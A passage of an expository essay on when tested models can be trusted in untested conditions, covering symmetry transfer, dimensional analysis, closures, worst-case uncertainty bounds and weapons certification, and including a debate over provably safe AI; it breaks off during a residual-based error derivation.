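The new error is at most the old one plus $\delta$. If the floor is level from south to north but slopes down by one degree towards the east, gravity lengthens the robot's stopping distance from 2.05 to about 2.49 metres. $\delta$ is then 44 centimetres, and the bound is 49 centimetres, which equals the actual error.

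The bound is usable because somebody can measure the slope with a spirit level before the robot heads east. $\delta$ describes the untested conditions, so knowing that it is small in all the tested ones is not enough. When a symmetry links two places that both have data, the data can show whether it is correct or incorrect. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "extrinsic" for a symmetry that leads from a place with data to a place without any. Every transfer into a regime without data is extrinsic, so the evidence that $\delta$ is small has to come from outside the data set.

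### Parity, a symmetry that turned out to be false

Until 1956, physicists generally assumed that the laws of nature would be the same in a mirror, a symmetry called parity. Experiments on electromagnetism and on the strong force inside atomic nuclei supported this assumption. That year Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had tested it for the weak force, which causes radioactive beta decay.

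Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues cooled cobalt-60 to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, so that a magnetic field could line up the spins of its nuclei, and counted the electrons emitted along the spin axis. In a mirror parallel to that axis, the nuclei spin the other way while the electrons keep their direction. If the laws were the same in the mirror, equal numbers of electrons would leave in both directions. In early 1957, Wu's group reported that more electrons left in one direction.

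A reflection preserves distances, so the transfer proof applies to it. Before 1956, a physicist could have used reflection symmetry to carry a bound over to weak decays, citing decades of experiments in which $\delta$ was too small to detect. But the weak force violates this symmetry about as much as possible. Many physicists then turned to a combined symmetry, in which the reflection also swaps matter for antimatter. In 1964, an experiment showed that this symmetry fails too, though only in about two in a thousand decays of one kind of particle.

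Mirror symmetry is still safe to use for a robot's brakes because the weak force has no noticeable effect on them. That judgement depends on knowing which forces operate in brakes. Experiments before 1956 had not tested the symmetry for the weak force, so they could not justify extending it to that force.

### The Buckingham pi theorem

Dimensional analysis can sometimes carry a result to a new size or speed, which rotations and shifts cannot do. People choose their units, so a true equation must stay true when everyone switches from metres to feet. In *Dimensionless machine learning*, Villar, Yao and colleagues (2022) treat this as an exact symmetry that applies in chemistry, ecology and economics as well as physics.

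The main result is the Buckingham pi theorem. If an equation relates $n$ quantities whose units involve $k$ independent base units, it is equivalent to an equation between $n-k$ dimensionless groups, which are combinations whose units cancel. Edgar Buckingham published it in 1914, although lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list versions from 1892 and 1911.

Take the drag force $F$ on a smooth sphere of diameter $d$ in a fluid that flows past at speed $v$, with density $\rho$ and viscosity $\mu$. These are five quantities, and their units involve kilograms, metres and seconds, so two groups remain. The usual choices are the drag coefficient and the Reynolds number:

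$$C_D=\frac{F}{\tfrac12\rho v^2\cdot\tfrac{\pi}{4}d^2},\qquad Re=\frac{\rho v d}{\mu},\qquad C_D=\varphi(Re).$$

A choice of units shows why a single function $\varphi$ is enough. Suppose we measure length in sphere diameters, time in units of the time the fluid takes to travel one diameter, and mass in units of the mass of a cube of fluid one diameter wide. In these units the diameter, speed and density all equal 1 and the viscosity equals $1/Re$, so the Reynolds number is the only number left that could affect the drag.

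The theorem does not give the function $\varphi$, which must be measured or computed. But one measurement at a given Reynolds number applies to every combination of size, speed and fluid with that Reynolds number.

### Testing a large sphere with a small one

Suppose engineers need the drag on a sphere one metre across in a wind of 30 metres per second, but have only a small water tunnel. Air's viscosity divided by its density is about 15 times that of water, so a sphere 0.1 metres across in water at 20 metres per second has the same Reynolds number, about 2 million. Testing the small sphere therefore covers the large sphere's Reynolds number, even though the large sphere is a new size in a new fluid.

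The drag coefficients below come from formulas that Clift, Grace and Weber fitted to experiments on smooth spheres. Subramanian reproduces these formulas in *Drag on spherical particles and steady settling velocities*.

| Sphere | Reynolds number | Drag coefficient | Drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m, in air at 30 m/s | 2,000,000 | 0.15 | 64 newtons |
| 0.1 m, in water at 20 m/s | 2,000,000 | 0.15 | 236 newtons |
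| 0.1 m, in water at 1 m/s | 100,000 | 0.50 | 2 newtons |

To convert the fast water test into a prediction for air, the engineers multiply the force by 0.27, the ratio of $\rho v^2d^2$ in air to its value in water. The same factor applies to the error of any model that depends on the same five quantities and has consistent units. If the model is 12 newtons out in the water, it is about 3.2 newtons out in the air, so the error shrinks in newtons but stays at 5% of the force.

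Now suppose the tunnel reaches only one metre per second. The engineers measure a drag coefficient of 0.50, assume it stays constant, and predict a drag of 213 newtons on the sphere in air. The true drag is 64 newtons, so their prediction is 3.3 times the true value. Overestimating drag is safe for someone choosing a pole to hold the sphere, but dangerous for someone relying on drag to slow it down.

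The cause is an abrupt change in the flow called the drag crisis. Lyotard, Shew and colleagues (2007) explain in *Polymer and surface roughness effects on the drag crisis for falling spheres* that the thin layer of fluid next to the surface becomes turbulent further upstream. The flow then follows the sphere further round before it separates, and the drag drops sharply. More tests at low speed would not have warned the engineers because, according to the formulas, the drag coefficient stays between 0.46 and 0.51 as the Reynolds number rises from 44,000 to 338,000, then falls to 0.09 by 400,000.

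The pi theorem connects only cases with equal Reynolds numbers, so the engineers' mistake doesn't contradict it. Going from a Reynolds number of 100,000 to 2 million requires assuming a limit on how steep $\varphi$ can be, the same kind of limit that the data on the machine part could not supply.

A simulation can fill in part of the curve. Suffa, Köstler and Rüde (2026), in *The Partially Saturated Cells Method for Complex Moving Geometries*, reproduced the crisis with good accuracy at Reynolds numbers up to one million, with a single run taking up to 96 hours on 32 GPUs. They had experimental data to compare with, but without such data the simulation would need its own error bound.

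### Variables missing from the list

The pi theorem gives reliable results only if the list of quantities includes every one that matters. Adding the height of the bumps on the sphere's surface creates a third group, the height divided by the diameter, so matching the Reynolds number is no longer enough. Physics Today's *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science* explains that two flows are similar only if every length, including the roughness, is in proportion. A 0.1-metre sphere with bumps 0.01 millimetres high therefore represents a 1-metre sphere with bumps 0.1 millimetres high.

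Leaving a seemingly minor variable out of a dimensional analysis can have large effects. Lyotard and colleagues dropped steel spheres through a two-metre tank of water and found that the drag crisis occurred at a Reynolds number of about 280,000 for smooth spheres. Grooves half a millimetre deep lowered that number to about 80,000, and adding ten parts per million of a polymer to the water lowered it to about 100,000 for smooth spheres. At 40 millimetres across, a grooved sphere had 46% less drag than a smooth one and fell at 3.4 metres per second instead of 2.5. The team also found that just after the crisis, the drag coefficient of a falling sphere is twice the value from wind tunnels, where a mount holds the sphere still, so the list of variables should also include how the sphere is held.

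According to NASA's *Drag of a Sphere*, engineers can reuse a measured drag coefficient in new conditions only if several groups match, including the Mach number, which is the speed divided by the speed of sound. The cavitation number also matters in the fast water test, because where water speeds up around an object, its pressure can fall so low that it cavitates, or boils into bubbles. This number is $(p-p_v)/(\tfrac12\rho v^2)$, where $p$ is the water's pressure and $p_v$ the pressure at which it boils. At 20 metres per second and atmospheric pressure, it is about 0.5. Brandner, Walker and colleagues studied clouds of such bubbles around a sphere at a Reynolds number of 1.5 million and cavitation numbers from 0.36 to 1.0, so the small sphere would probably cavitate, which a sphere in air cannot do. The 236-newton figure applies only if the tunnel keeps the water under enough pressure to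 prevent cavitation.

An engineer can find out about roughness and cavitation from a textbook. It is much worse if nobody knows that a quantity is missing. Villar and colleagues give the example of the light that a perfectly black object emits because of its temperature. Physicists before 1900 would have listed the wavelength $\lambda$, the temperature $T$, the speed of light $c$ and Boltzmann's constant $k_B$, which converts temperature into energy. No dimensionless group can be made from these four, so the units alone force the intensity to be

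$$B = C\,\frac{c\,k_B T}{\lambda^4},$$

with the same number $C$ in all conditions. For an object at room temperature, this formula with $C=2$ is right to within 3% at a wavelength of one millimetre. For green light it is too high by a factor of more than $10^{39}$.

The missing quantity was Planck's constant, $h$, which Max Planck introduced in 1900 to fit the measurements. Including $h$ gives a dimensionless group, $hc/(\lambda k_BT)$, which is about 0.05 at one millimetre and about 96 for green light. The two conditions were never similar, but the difference could not be expressed without $h$. Villar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot discover a missing constant.

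### Groups that will not match or will not go away

Even with a complete list, engineers may be unable to match every group at once. Ship designers tow small models to predict drag. A hull's waves depend on the Froude number, $v/\sqrt{gL}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $L$ is the hull's length, while the water's friction depends on the Reynolds number. A model one twenty-fifth as long as the ship has the right Froude number at a fifth of the speed, but its Reynolds number is 125 times too small. Matching both would require a liquid whose ratio of viscosity to density is 1/125 of water's, and no practical one exists. Designers usually match the Froude number and calculate the friction separately, so the friction part of the prediction depends on a closure.

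It is tempting to ignore any group that is very small. Often this is fine. The air moves past the large sphere at about 9% of the speed of sound, and the water moves past the small one at little more than 1%, so compressibility hardly matters in either case. But Grigory Barenblatt, a Russian mathematician, showed that a group can go on mattering however small it becomes. Suppose that a result depends on an ordinary group $\Pi_1$ and a tiny one $\Pi_2$. Under complete similarity, the result settles at a fixed, non-zero value as $\Pi_2$ shrinks, so it is safe to drop $\Pi_2$. Under incomplete similarity, it instead behaves like

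$$\Phi(\Pi_1,\Pi_2)\approx \Pi_2^{\,\alpha}\,\Psi(\Pi_1),$$

and never settles. The units do not determine the exponent $\alpha$. Somebody has to derive it from the equations or measure it by varying $\Pi_2$.

The measurements of turbulent convection in cold helium seem to behave this way. In the fit, the Nusselt number grew as the Rayleigh number to the power 0.309, which means that the heat crossing each square metre falls slowly as the fluid gets deeper. An exponent of 1/3, which would mean that depth has no effect, might be expected because most of the temperature difference between the floor and the ceiling occurs in two very thin layers. Although the exponents are close, an engineer who started from the low end of the data and used 1/3 over all eleven powers of ten in Rayleigh number would predict nearly twice the measured heat.

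### Symmetry and units in learned models

Developers can build a symmetry into a learned model, so that the part of the transfer proof about the model holds exactly. But if the world breaks the symmetry by $\delta$ at some pair of states, then by the same inequality the model's errors at those two states add up to at least $\delta$. At least one error is therefore $\delta/2$ or more, however much data the developers collect.

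Wang, Zhu and colleagues proved floors of this kind for error averaged over all the data, and tested them on printed digits using a network that gives the same answer when an image is flipped or rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so the network should get half of the 6s and 9s wrong, which is 10% of all digits. Its error was 7.5%, below the floor, probably because an upside-down 9 does not look exactly like a 6 in some fonts. An ordinary network had an error of 3.4%. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) extends the analysis to whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

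An extrinsic symmetry can also hurt performance where there are data. In another experiment by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, a simulated robot had to push one object left and another right on a surface whose two sides were different shades of grey. The data never included mirror images of these scenes. A network with built-in mirror symmetry succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network, because the symmetric network could tell left from right only by learning the pattern of shades. These results all concern error on the kind of data used in training, so they don't bound the error elsewhere.

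Villar and colleagues tested their method outside the training range. The method turns the inputs into dimensionless groups, trains a network on those, and converts the network's output back into physical units. They used it to predict the motion of two weights hanging on springs, one below the other, and compared its predictions with those of a network given the raw quantities. Both networks had a built-in energy law. The table gives the relative error, where 0 is perfect.

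| Test data | Raw quantities | Dimensionless groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranges as in training | 0.0055 | 0.0061 |
| Every quantity involving mass multiplied by 3 to 7 | 0.3669 | 0.0089 |
| Masses, springs and lengths from wider ranges | 0.1885 | 0.0435 |

In the second test, the masses, spring stiffnesses and momenta all grow by the same factor, so the weights follow the same path as before. This gives the network new raw inputs without changing the dimensionless groups, and the error hardly changes. In the third test, the groups themselves take new values. For example, the ratio of the two masses, which was at most 2 in training, can now reach 5. The dimensionless network is still more accurate than the comparison model, but its error is seven times its error in familiar conditions, and the pi theorem puts no limit on how large the error could be.

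A recent benchmark consists entirely of this harder kind of test. In *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the temperature along a metre-long rod after one end suddenly becomes hot. The governing group is the Fourier number, $\alpha t/L^2$, where $\alpha$ here measures how fast heat spreads through the material, $t$ is the time and $L$ is the rod's length. They point out that a result at one Fourier number applies to every rod with the same number. For example, a rod of the same material but a tenth as long reaches in one second the state that the long rod reaches in 100. But they trained on Fourier numbers from 0.001 to 0.009 and tested outside that range. Transfer doesn't help on this benchmark, because changing the rod's size or material can't turn a result inside the range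 into one outside it.

At a Fourier number of 0.0009, only 10% below the range, a standard physics-informed network, whose training penalises violations of the heat equation, had an $R^2$ of 0.604, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A modified version, with a logarithmic time scale and the correct temperatures fixed at both ends, reached 0.9997 there and 0.959 at 0.00075. These scores are better for comparing the networks than for judging their accuracy, because the formula the paper gives as the exact solution does not start from the uniform temperature the paper describes. The modified network's training also penalised violations of the heat equation at times before the range began. At those times, the network relied on the equation and the starting temperature, both of which Yadav and colleagues already knew.

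## Reliable laws with unreliable parts

Conservation of energy gave one equation for the water-cooled machine part but left two unknowns, its temperature and the heat flowing out to the water. In most physical models, the unknowns outnumber the conservation equations by more. At each point of a moving material, conservation of mass and momentum gives four equations with ten unknowns: the density, three components of velocity and six components of internal stress. To make a prediction, engineers must add equations called closures, which relate the stress to the motion, and find the numbers in them by experiment. Water, toothpaste and steel obey the same conservation laws, and most of the differences in how they move come from their closures.

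A typical physical model therefore combines laws that nobody doubts with relations that may be rough. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, call this a composite model. They write the reliable part as

$$R(u,\tau;r)=0,$$

where $u$ is the state of the system, $r$ describes the situation and $\tau$ is the quantity that the laws leave undetermined. For the machine part, $u$ is the temperature $T$, $r$ includes the power $P$ and the water temperature $T_w$, and $\tau$ is the heat flowing out. The equation is $C\,dT/dt-P+\tau=0$. The closure is an approximation

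$$\tau\approx\tau_m(u;s,\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the numbers that people fit to data, such as the cooling coefficient $k$, and $s$ stands for the conditions that matter to the closure. The conditions in $s$ can be quite different from those in $r$, which describe the whole system.

### Where to put the error term

Fitting $\theta$ is not enough if the closure has the wrong form. King, Arsenlis and colleagues, in *Uncertainties in Predictions of Material Performance using Experimental Data*, give an example in which analysts time an object falling from each of the first six floors of a tower and want to predict the times for floors seven to ten, which have not been built yet. The simulated times are too short, and adjusting the parameters cannot fully correct them. If the analysts ignore this and extrapolate, the true times fall outside their stated uncertainty range.

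In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed adding a correction to the model's output:

$$z=\rho\,\eta(x,\theta)+\delta(x)+e.$$

In this formula, $z$ is an observation, $\eta$ is the simulation's output under conditions $x$, $\rho$ is a scale factor and $e$ is measurement error. The function $\delta(x)$ is a statistical estimate of the remaining gap between simulation and reality. The method is now very common. According to King and colleagues, it is suitable when there are enough data to fit $\delta$ and reason to believe that $\delta$ keeps the same form in the new conditions.

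The correction term $\delta$ doesn't help with a quantity that nobody has observed. At 10 kilowatts, the model's predicted temperature for the machine part was 2 degrees too low, so $\delta$ is 2 degrees there. Suppose engineers want to know how quickly the part cools once the power is off. They can't convert a correction of 2 degrees into a correction in seconds. They would need a separate error term for the cooling time, and they have no cooling data to fit it with.

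Oliver and colleagues put the error term inside the closure instead. If the laws in $R$ are reliable, any mismatch between model and data has to come from the closure, so they replace $\tau$ by $\tau_m+\varepsilon$ throughout:

$$R(u,\tau_m+\varepsilon;r)=0,\qquad y=\mathcal{Y}(u,\tau_m+\varepsilon;r),\qquad q=\mathcal{Q}(u,\tau_m+\varepsilon;r).$$

The observed quantity $y$ and the unobserved quantity $q$ now depend on the same $\varepsilon$, so data on $y$ also affect the prediction of $q$.

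For the machine part, this means changing $k$ from 1 to 0.83 kilowatts per degree. If the part takes 50 kilojoules to warm by one degree, the model then predicts that it will lose half its excess temperature in 42 seconds instead of 35. At 50 kilowatts, the new $k$ gives the 98 °C calculated earlier, whereas adding 2 degrees to the model's output would give only 90 °C.

### A damper that warms up

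Oliver and colleagues then calibrate the model by using Bayes' theorem to fit $\theta$ and the size of $\varepsilon$ to data. Next, they validate it by checking whether all the available data, including data they did not use for fitting, are plausible outcomes of the calibrated model. Finally, in predictive assessment, they ask whether those tests were relevant to the prediction they want to make.

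Their worked example is a mass on a spring, with a damper that resists motion like a car's shock absorber. Newton's second law is the reliable part:

$$m\ddot{x}=f_s+f_d.$$

The closures are $f_s=-kx$ for the spring and $f_d=-c\dot{x}$ for the damper. The mass starts at rest, 4 units from equilibrium. The modeller has measurements of its position at eight later times for each of two masses, 1 and 2, with a typical error of 0.01, and wants to predict the maximum speed of a mass of 5. The data come from a simulation in which the damper's fluid warms and thins, so the true $c$ changes over time.

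A modeller who trusts both closures gets $k\approx2.95$, close to the true value of 3, and $c\approx0.8$. The fitted curve looks good, but at three of the eight times the measured position is so far from the prediction that its plausibility score is about one in a million or less. Oliver and colleagues suggest rejecting anything below 0.05 or 0.01, so they reject the model. The model would have predicted the maximum speed to within about 1%, but the modeller had no way of knowing that.

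If the modeller learns that the damper closure is wrong but not why, a wider $\varepsilon$ can cover the data. Oliver and colleagues still refuse to extrapolate, because the modeller has no reason to think the same $\varepsilon$ will be wide enough for a heavier mass.

They do extrapolate once the warming of the damper is taken into account. A heavier mass moves and loses energy more slowly, so the damper should stay cooler and $c$ should vary less. A range of $c$ that is wide enough for a mass of 1 should then be more than wide enough for a mass of 5. With $c$ allowed to vary, every observation at masses of 1 and 2 scores at least about 0.4. Separate fits to the two sets of data are consistent with this explanation, since the standard deviation of $c$ falls by 44%, from 0.041 for a mass of 1 to 0.023 for a mass of 2. The true maximum speed for a mass of 5, about 2.6, has a reasonable probability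 under the final prediction.

This is an easy case because the simulation contains exactly the mechanism the modeller guessed. A trend across two masses is also weak evidence. But the measurements were the same in all three states of knowledge, and only the physical explanation justified using them for a mass of 5.

### When the whole system may be extrapolated

A mass of 5 is outside the tested range, but the damper would still operate within the conditions already tested. In the simulation, a mass of 1 reaches a speed of nearly 5, so the damper has already run faster and hotter than it would with a mass of 5.

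*Validating the Prediction of Unobserved Quantities* (Moser, Terejanu and colleagues, 2012) gives the general condition for extrapolating the whole system to new values of $r$. Each closure must stay within the values of $s$ for which it has been calibrated and tested, so that the extrapolation relies only on the reliable laws. *Research Challenges in VUQ* (Moser, 2012) adds that the prediction must not be sensitive to uncertainties that had little effect on the observed quantities, and that the remaining uncertainty must be small enough for the decision.

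A new building can meet this closure condition. Oliver and colleagues point out that its shape and loads belong to $r$, whereas the closure for its steel depends on local conditions such as temperature and strain (how far each small piece stretches relative to its length). A laboratory can test that closure on a single bar. Ordinary structural steel stretches in proportion to the load up to a strain of about 0.1%. If every piece of the building stays below that strain, engineers need no new data on steel, even if the building's shape is unusual.

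The engineers can only check the strains the model predicts, and those could be wrong because the closure is being used outside its tested range. A margin avoids this circularity. Suppose the laboratory has bounded the closure's error for all strains up to 0.1%, and the engineers prove that no closure within that error lets any strain exceed 0.08%. If the load builds up gradually from zero, the strain has to pass through the values between 0.08% and 0.1% before it can leave the tested range. The proof rules out those values while the strain is still within the range, so the strain never leaves it. A guarantee could use the same kind of argument to satisfy the domain condition.

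Steel inside a nuclear reactor doesn't meet the closure condition. King and colleagues describe plans to extend the life of existing reactors to 80 years. The closure needed here relates a metal's properties to the radiation it has absorbed. Test reactors take too long to produce the highest doses of interest, so researchers use ion beams, which can produce them in days. But neutrons in a reactor knock atoms out of place 100 to 1,000 times more slowly, which gives the atoms more time to move between hits, and they also turn some atoms into other elements. The damage rate and the type of particle belong to $s$, so applying ion-beam results to a reactor means extrapolating the closure itself. Conservation laws don't justify that extrapolation, so researchers need a model of how the damage happens, which will have closures of its own.

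The prediction for the machine part at 50 kilowatts fails for the same reason. The closure was tested only with the part 12 degrees warmer than the water, but the prediction needs it at a difference of 60 degrees. Engineers could fix this cheaply by putting a plate with the same surface in the same flow of water, heating it to 98 °C and measuring how much heat it loses. They could then predict the part's temperature at 50 kilowatts before anyone runs it at that power.

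Like the pi theorem, the closure condition is reliable only if the list of variables, here $s$, is complete. Simple laboratory tests may not vary a missing quantity, and tests of larger systems may be insensitive to it. Oliver and colleagues recommend many cheap tests of single closures, then fewer tests on increasingly complete systems, which offer the best chance of finding an unexpected phenomenon. They acknowledge that their method may miss a phenomenon that nobody has recognised.

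An adversary could also change the closure. In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*, Omohundro gives the example of someone tampering with the manufacture of steel beams. The strains in the building might all be within the tested range, but the laboratory tested different steel.

### Bounding the outcome over every possible closure

Oliver and colleagues represent $\varepsilon$ by a probability distribution, so the probabilities their method yields depend on the distribution they chose. A worst-case analysis replaces the fitted closure with the set of all relations that physics permits and finds the worst outcome over that set. This bound holds as long as the true relation is in the set.

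How useful the bound is depends on what the analyst can exclude. The table shows the effect for the machine part at 50 kilowatts, based on the one measurement at 10 kilowatts. Each row keeps the assumptions from the rows above it.

| Assumption about the heat flowing out | Highest steady temperature |
|---|---|
| Heat never flows from the water into the warmer part | No limit |
| The heat flow never falls as the part gets hotter | No limit |
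| The heat flow per degree of difference never falls | 98 °C |

Only the assumption in the top row, the second law of thermodynamics, is a law of physics. The next one guarantees that at least 10 kilowatts flow out of a hotter part, which is less than the 50 coming in. The last one guarantees at least 0.83 kilowatts per degree, which is enough to exclude boiling. That assumption is reasonable for a warm surface in water, but it fails on very hot surfaces, where a film of steam can form and insulate the metal.

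Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, turned the worst-case idea into a general method for bounding the probability of failure. Let $G$ be the true function from inputs to outcome and $\mathbb{P}$ the true probability distribution of the inputs. Both may be unknown. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all pairs $(f,\mu)$ of a function and a distribution that fit the available information. If the true pair is in $\mathcal{A}$, then

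$$\inf_{(f,\mu)\in\mathcal{A}}\mu[f\text{ fails}]\;\le\;\mathbb{P}[G\text{ fails}]\;\le\;\sup_{(f,\mu)\in\mathcal{A}}\mu[f\text{ fails}].$$

The system is safe if the upper bound on its probability of failure is no higher than the acceptable probability, and unsafe if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise there is not enough information to decide.

For example, suppose a quantity always lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.1. The probability that it reaches 0.5 is at most 20%. The worst distribution attains this bound by putting 20% of the probability at exactly 0.5 and the rest at 0, so no tighter bound is possible without more information.

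Owhadi and colleagues applied the method to a laboratory at the California Institute of Technology that fires steel balls 1.8 millimetres across at steel plates. A shot fails if the ball does not make a hole. The plates are 1.5 to 2.7 millimetres thick, and the balls hit them at 2.1 to 2.8 kilometres per second, at angles up to 30 degrees from head-on. Thickness, speed and angle vary independently, with unknown distributions, and the average hole area is between 5.5 and 7.5 square millimetres.

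| Information about how the hole depends on the inputs | Method | Upper bound on failure |
|---|---|---|
| The most that each input can change the area | McDiarmid's inequality | 66.4% |
| The most that each input can change the area | Optimal bound | 43.7% |
| A formula for the area | Optimal bound | 37.9% |

McDiarmid's inequality is a standard result in probability. Changing the thickness, angle or speed alone can change the area by at most 8.86, 4.17 or 7.20 square millimetres respectively, so the inequality gives

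$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\times5.5^2}{8.86^2+4.17^2+7.20^2}\right)\approx0.664.$$

Owhadi and colleagues improved the bound to 43.7% without new data, by solving the worst-case problem exactly. In the worst case behind the 37.9% figure, all the balls arrive head-on at 2.289 kilometres per second, just too slow to pierce the thickest plates. Those plates make up 37.9% of the total, and the rest are the thinnest. Holes in the thin plates have an area of about 8.9 square millimetres, so the average over all plates is 5.5 square millimetres. Narrowing the range of angles would therefore not improve this bound, but better information about the thickness probably would.

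These bounds are far too loose for safety engineering. Owhadi and colleagues cite an aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even when the formula is treated as exact, the bound is 37.9%, because the analyst knows so little about the distributions of the inputs. The formula may not be exact, since its creators fitted it to 56 experiments. The bound also comes from a computer search for the worst case, with no proof that the search found it, so the reported figure could be too low.

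*Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* (2012) replaces the formula with records of past shots and a limit on how steeply the hole area can change. That limit is again difficult to justify. The records also contain two different hole areas for the same thickness, angle and speed, so no function of those three inputs can fit all the data exactly.

Worst-case bounds also make designs more expensive. *Uncertainty Quantification of Material Properties in Ballistic Impact of Magnesium Alloys* (2022) compared worst-case bounds on the probability of failure with an ordinary estimate from random sampling, for a projectile hitting a plate at 1,000 metres per second. The bounds were higher throughout. *A Learning-Based Optimal Uncertainty Quantification Method* (2022) notes that tighter bounds make certification more economical. A designer with a loose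 bound may have to use a thicker plate than the job requires.

### Can sound models be tight enough to use?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and has called it "risible" to claim that people can build sound overapproximations that are not vacuous. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* gives some of the reasons. A world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans, as Tegmark and Omohundro seemed to propose, would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

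Ammann replies, as other defenders do, that a guarantee must be sound but need not be precise. Besides the check on viral proteins, Ammann cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play in a simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, and the engineers modeled it by adding three imaginary springs. This crude closure works, but Ammann acknowledges that it has no certified error bound. It is evidence that rough models can support good performance, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove how wrong those models are.

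For DNA synthesis, Omohundro instead proposes that a biosafety board list the permitted sequences, so the synthesiser would only have to prove that it refuses all others. That looks far more feasible because the proof no longer involves any biology, but for the same reason the guarantee doesn't cover the board's mistakes.

Some bounds are loose only because of how people calculate them. Omohundro gives the example of computing $x-x$ when $x$ is between 0 and 1. The simplest interval arithmetic treats the two $x$'s as unrelated and returns a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Better methods keep track of the fact that both $x$'s are the same number, and AI that is good at mathematics should help a great deal with this. Such AI can't help in the same way when a bound is loose because nobody has measured a closure.

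Ammann accepts that the approach suits fields with solid scientific understanding and little chaotic behaviour, such as managing electrical grids, and does not suit chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, and about the dangers of near-future AI when asked why it matters. Ammann responds that securing critical infrastructure would already reduce those dangers considerably.

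The closure condition suggests that each of them is right about different systems. Engineers can test a grid's cables and transformers over their operating range. But nobody can yet list all the variables that matter in human cells or human psychology, so nobody can say whether a closure is within its tested range.

The two sides have had little practical evidence to argue over. In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*, Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would design and build a mechanical lock with a proof that it cannot be picked. The design and at least three working copies are due by the end of 2026. The person who took the bet, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, later put the chance of winning below 10% because no relevant project had started. The lack of projects is only weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible.

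### Certifying nuclear weapons without testing them

Governments already rely on composite models for some high-stakes decisions. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, after more than a thousand tests. According to the US National Academies, the directors of three national laboratories must still tell the Secretary of Energy every year whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether testing needs to resume. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the main method for this assessment is the quantification of margins and uncertainties, which the laboratories began developing in 2001.

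The method compares how much room for error a weapon has with how wrong the calculations might be. For example, the first stage of a weapon must release enough energy to set off the second. Suppose the laboratories estimate that the first stage releases at least 10 units and the second needs 7, so the margin $M$ is 3. If the true output might be 1 unit lower than estimated and the true requirement 1 unit higher, the uncertainty $U$ is 2 and the ratio $M/U$ is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that the lowest credible output exceeds the highest credible requirement.

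Congress asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to evaluate the method. The Council's 2009 report called the method "sound and valuable" and recommended wider use, but the chapter on how the laboratories apply it, *Use of the QMU Methodology*, describes serious gaps in the estimates of $U$. The simulations leave out some physical phenomena and treat others crudely. Where scientists don't understand the explosion in detail, they use four adjustable parameters, called knobs, set to match past nuclear tests and related experiments. The report describes the knobs as the largest gap in scientific understanding of the process. They work like closures supported mainly by tests that ended in 1992.

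The laboratories also had no common definition of $U$. If the uncertainty in the second stage's requirement follows a bell curve and its share of $U$ is one standard deviation, there is a 16% chance the true requirement is higher than the "highest credible" one. If its share is two standard deviations, the chance is about 2%. The laboratories tried to choose values wide enough to cover every possibility, and asked for a ratio well above 1 because they knew those values were uncertain too.

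Probabilities of this kind can also hide whether weapons fail independently or all together. The report compares two hypothetical designs. In the first, manufacturing variation causes 10% of the weapons to fail. In the second, scientists are unsure about a property of the material, so there is a 90% chance that all of the weapons work and a 10% chance that none do. Using two weapons raises the chance that at least one works to 99% for the first design but leaves it at 90% for the second. Errors in a closure are like the uncertainty about the material, because every copy of the system shares them.

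The National Academies conclude that only comparison with experiment can measure model error, and that there is no clear way to estimate it for an experiment that nobody has done. Deciding whether a new case is similar enough to the old ones depends heavily on expert judgement. This seems a reasonable basis for monitoring weapons that are ageing copies of tested designs, where the changes are usually small and $M/U$ can show a trend over time.

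It is a much weaker basis for a new design. The National Research Council thought the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without nuclear tests if it was "close" enough to tested ones, and it recommended that they look for ways to measure closeness. To meet the closure condition, such a measure would have to show that the new warhead uses each of the four knobs only in conditions the old tests covered. That is hard to show when the knobs stand for physics nobody fully understands.

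## Computing an error bound from the equations alone

The National Academies concluded that only experiments can show how far a model's physics differs from the real world's. But a prediction can also be wrong because someone solved the right equation inaccurately, and we can bound that part of the error without an experiment or the exact solution.

The bound starts from the residual, which is the amount by which a proposed solution fails to satisfy the equation. Suppose we estimate $\sqrt2$, a solution of $x^2=2$, as 1.41. Squaring 1.41 gives 1.9881, so the residual is 0.0119. The error is 0.0119 divided by $\sqrt2+1.41$, and since $\sqrt2$ is larger than 1.41, the error is less than 0.0119/2.82, or about 0.0042. A residual-based certificate applies the same reasoning to equations that describe change.

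### From the residual to the error

Suppose that a quantity $u$ obeys $du/dt=f(u)$ and that a predictor supplies a smooth curve $\hat u(t)$. Its residual is

$$r(t)=\frac{d\hat u}{dt}-f(\hat u(t)).$$

Anyone who has the predictor and the equation can calculate $r$. Subtracting the predictor's curve from the exact solution gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(u-\hat u)=f(u)-f(\hat u)-r(t).$$

Let $D(t)=|u(t)-\hat u(t)|$ be the error, and let $L$ be a number that the slope of $f$ never exceeds. The difference between $f(u)$ and $f(\hat u)$ then widens the gap at a rate of at most $LD$, and the residual widens it at a rate of at most $|r|$:

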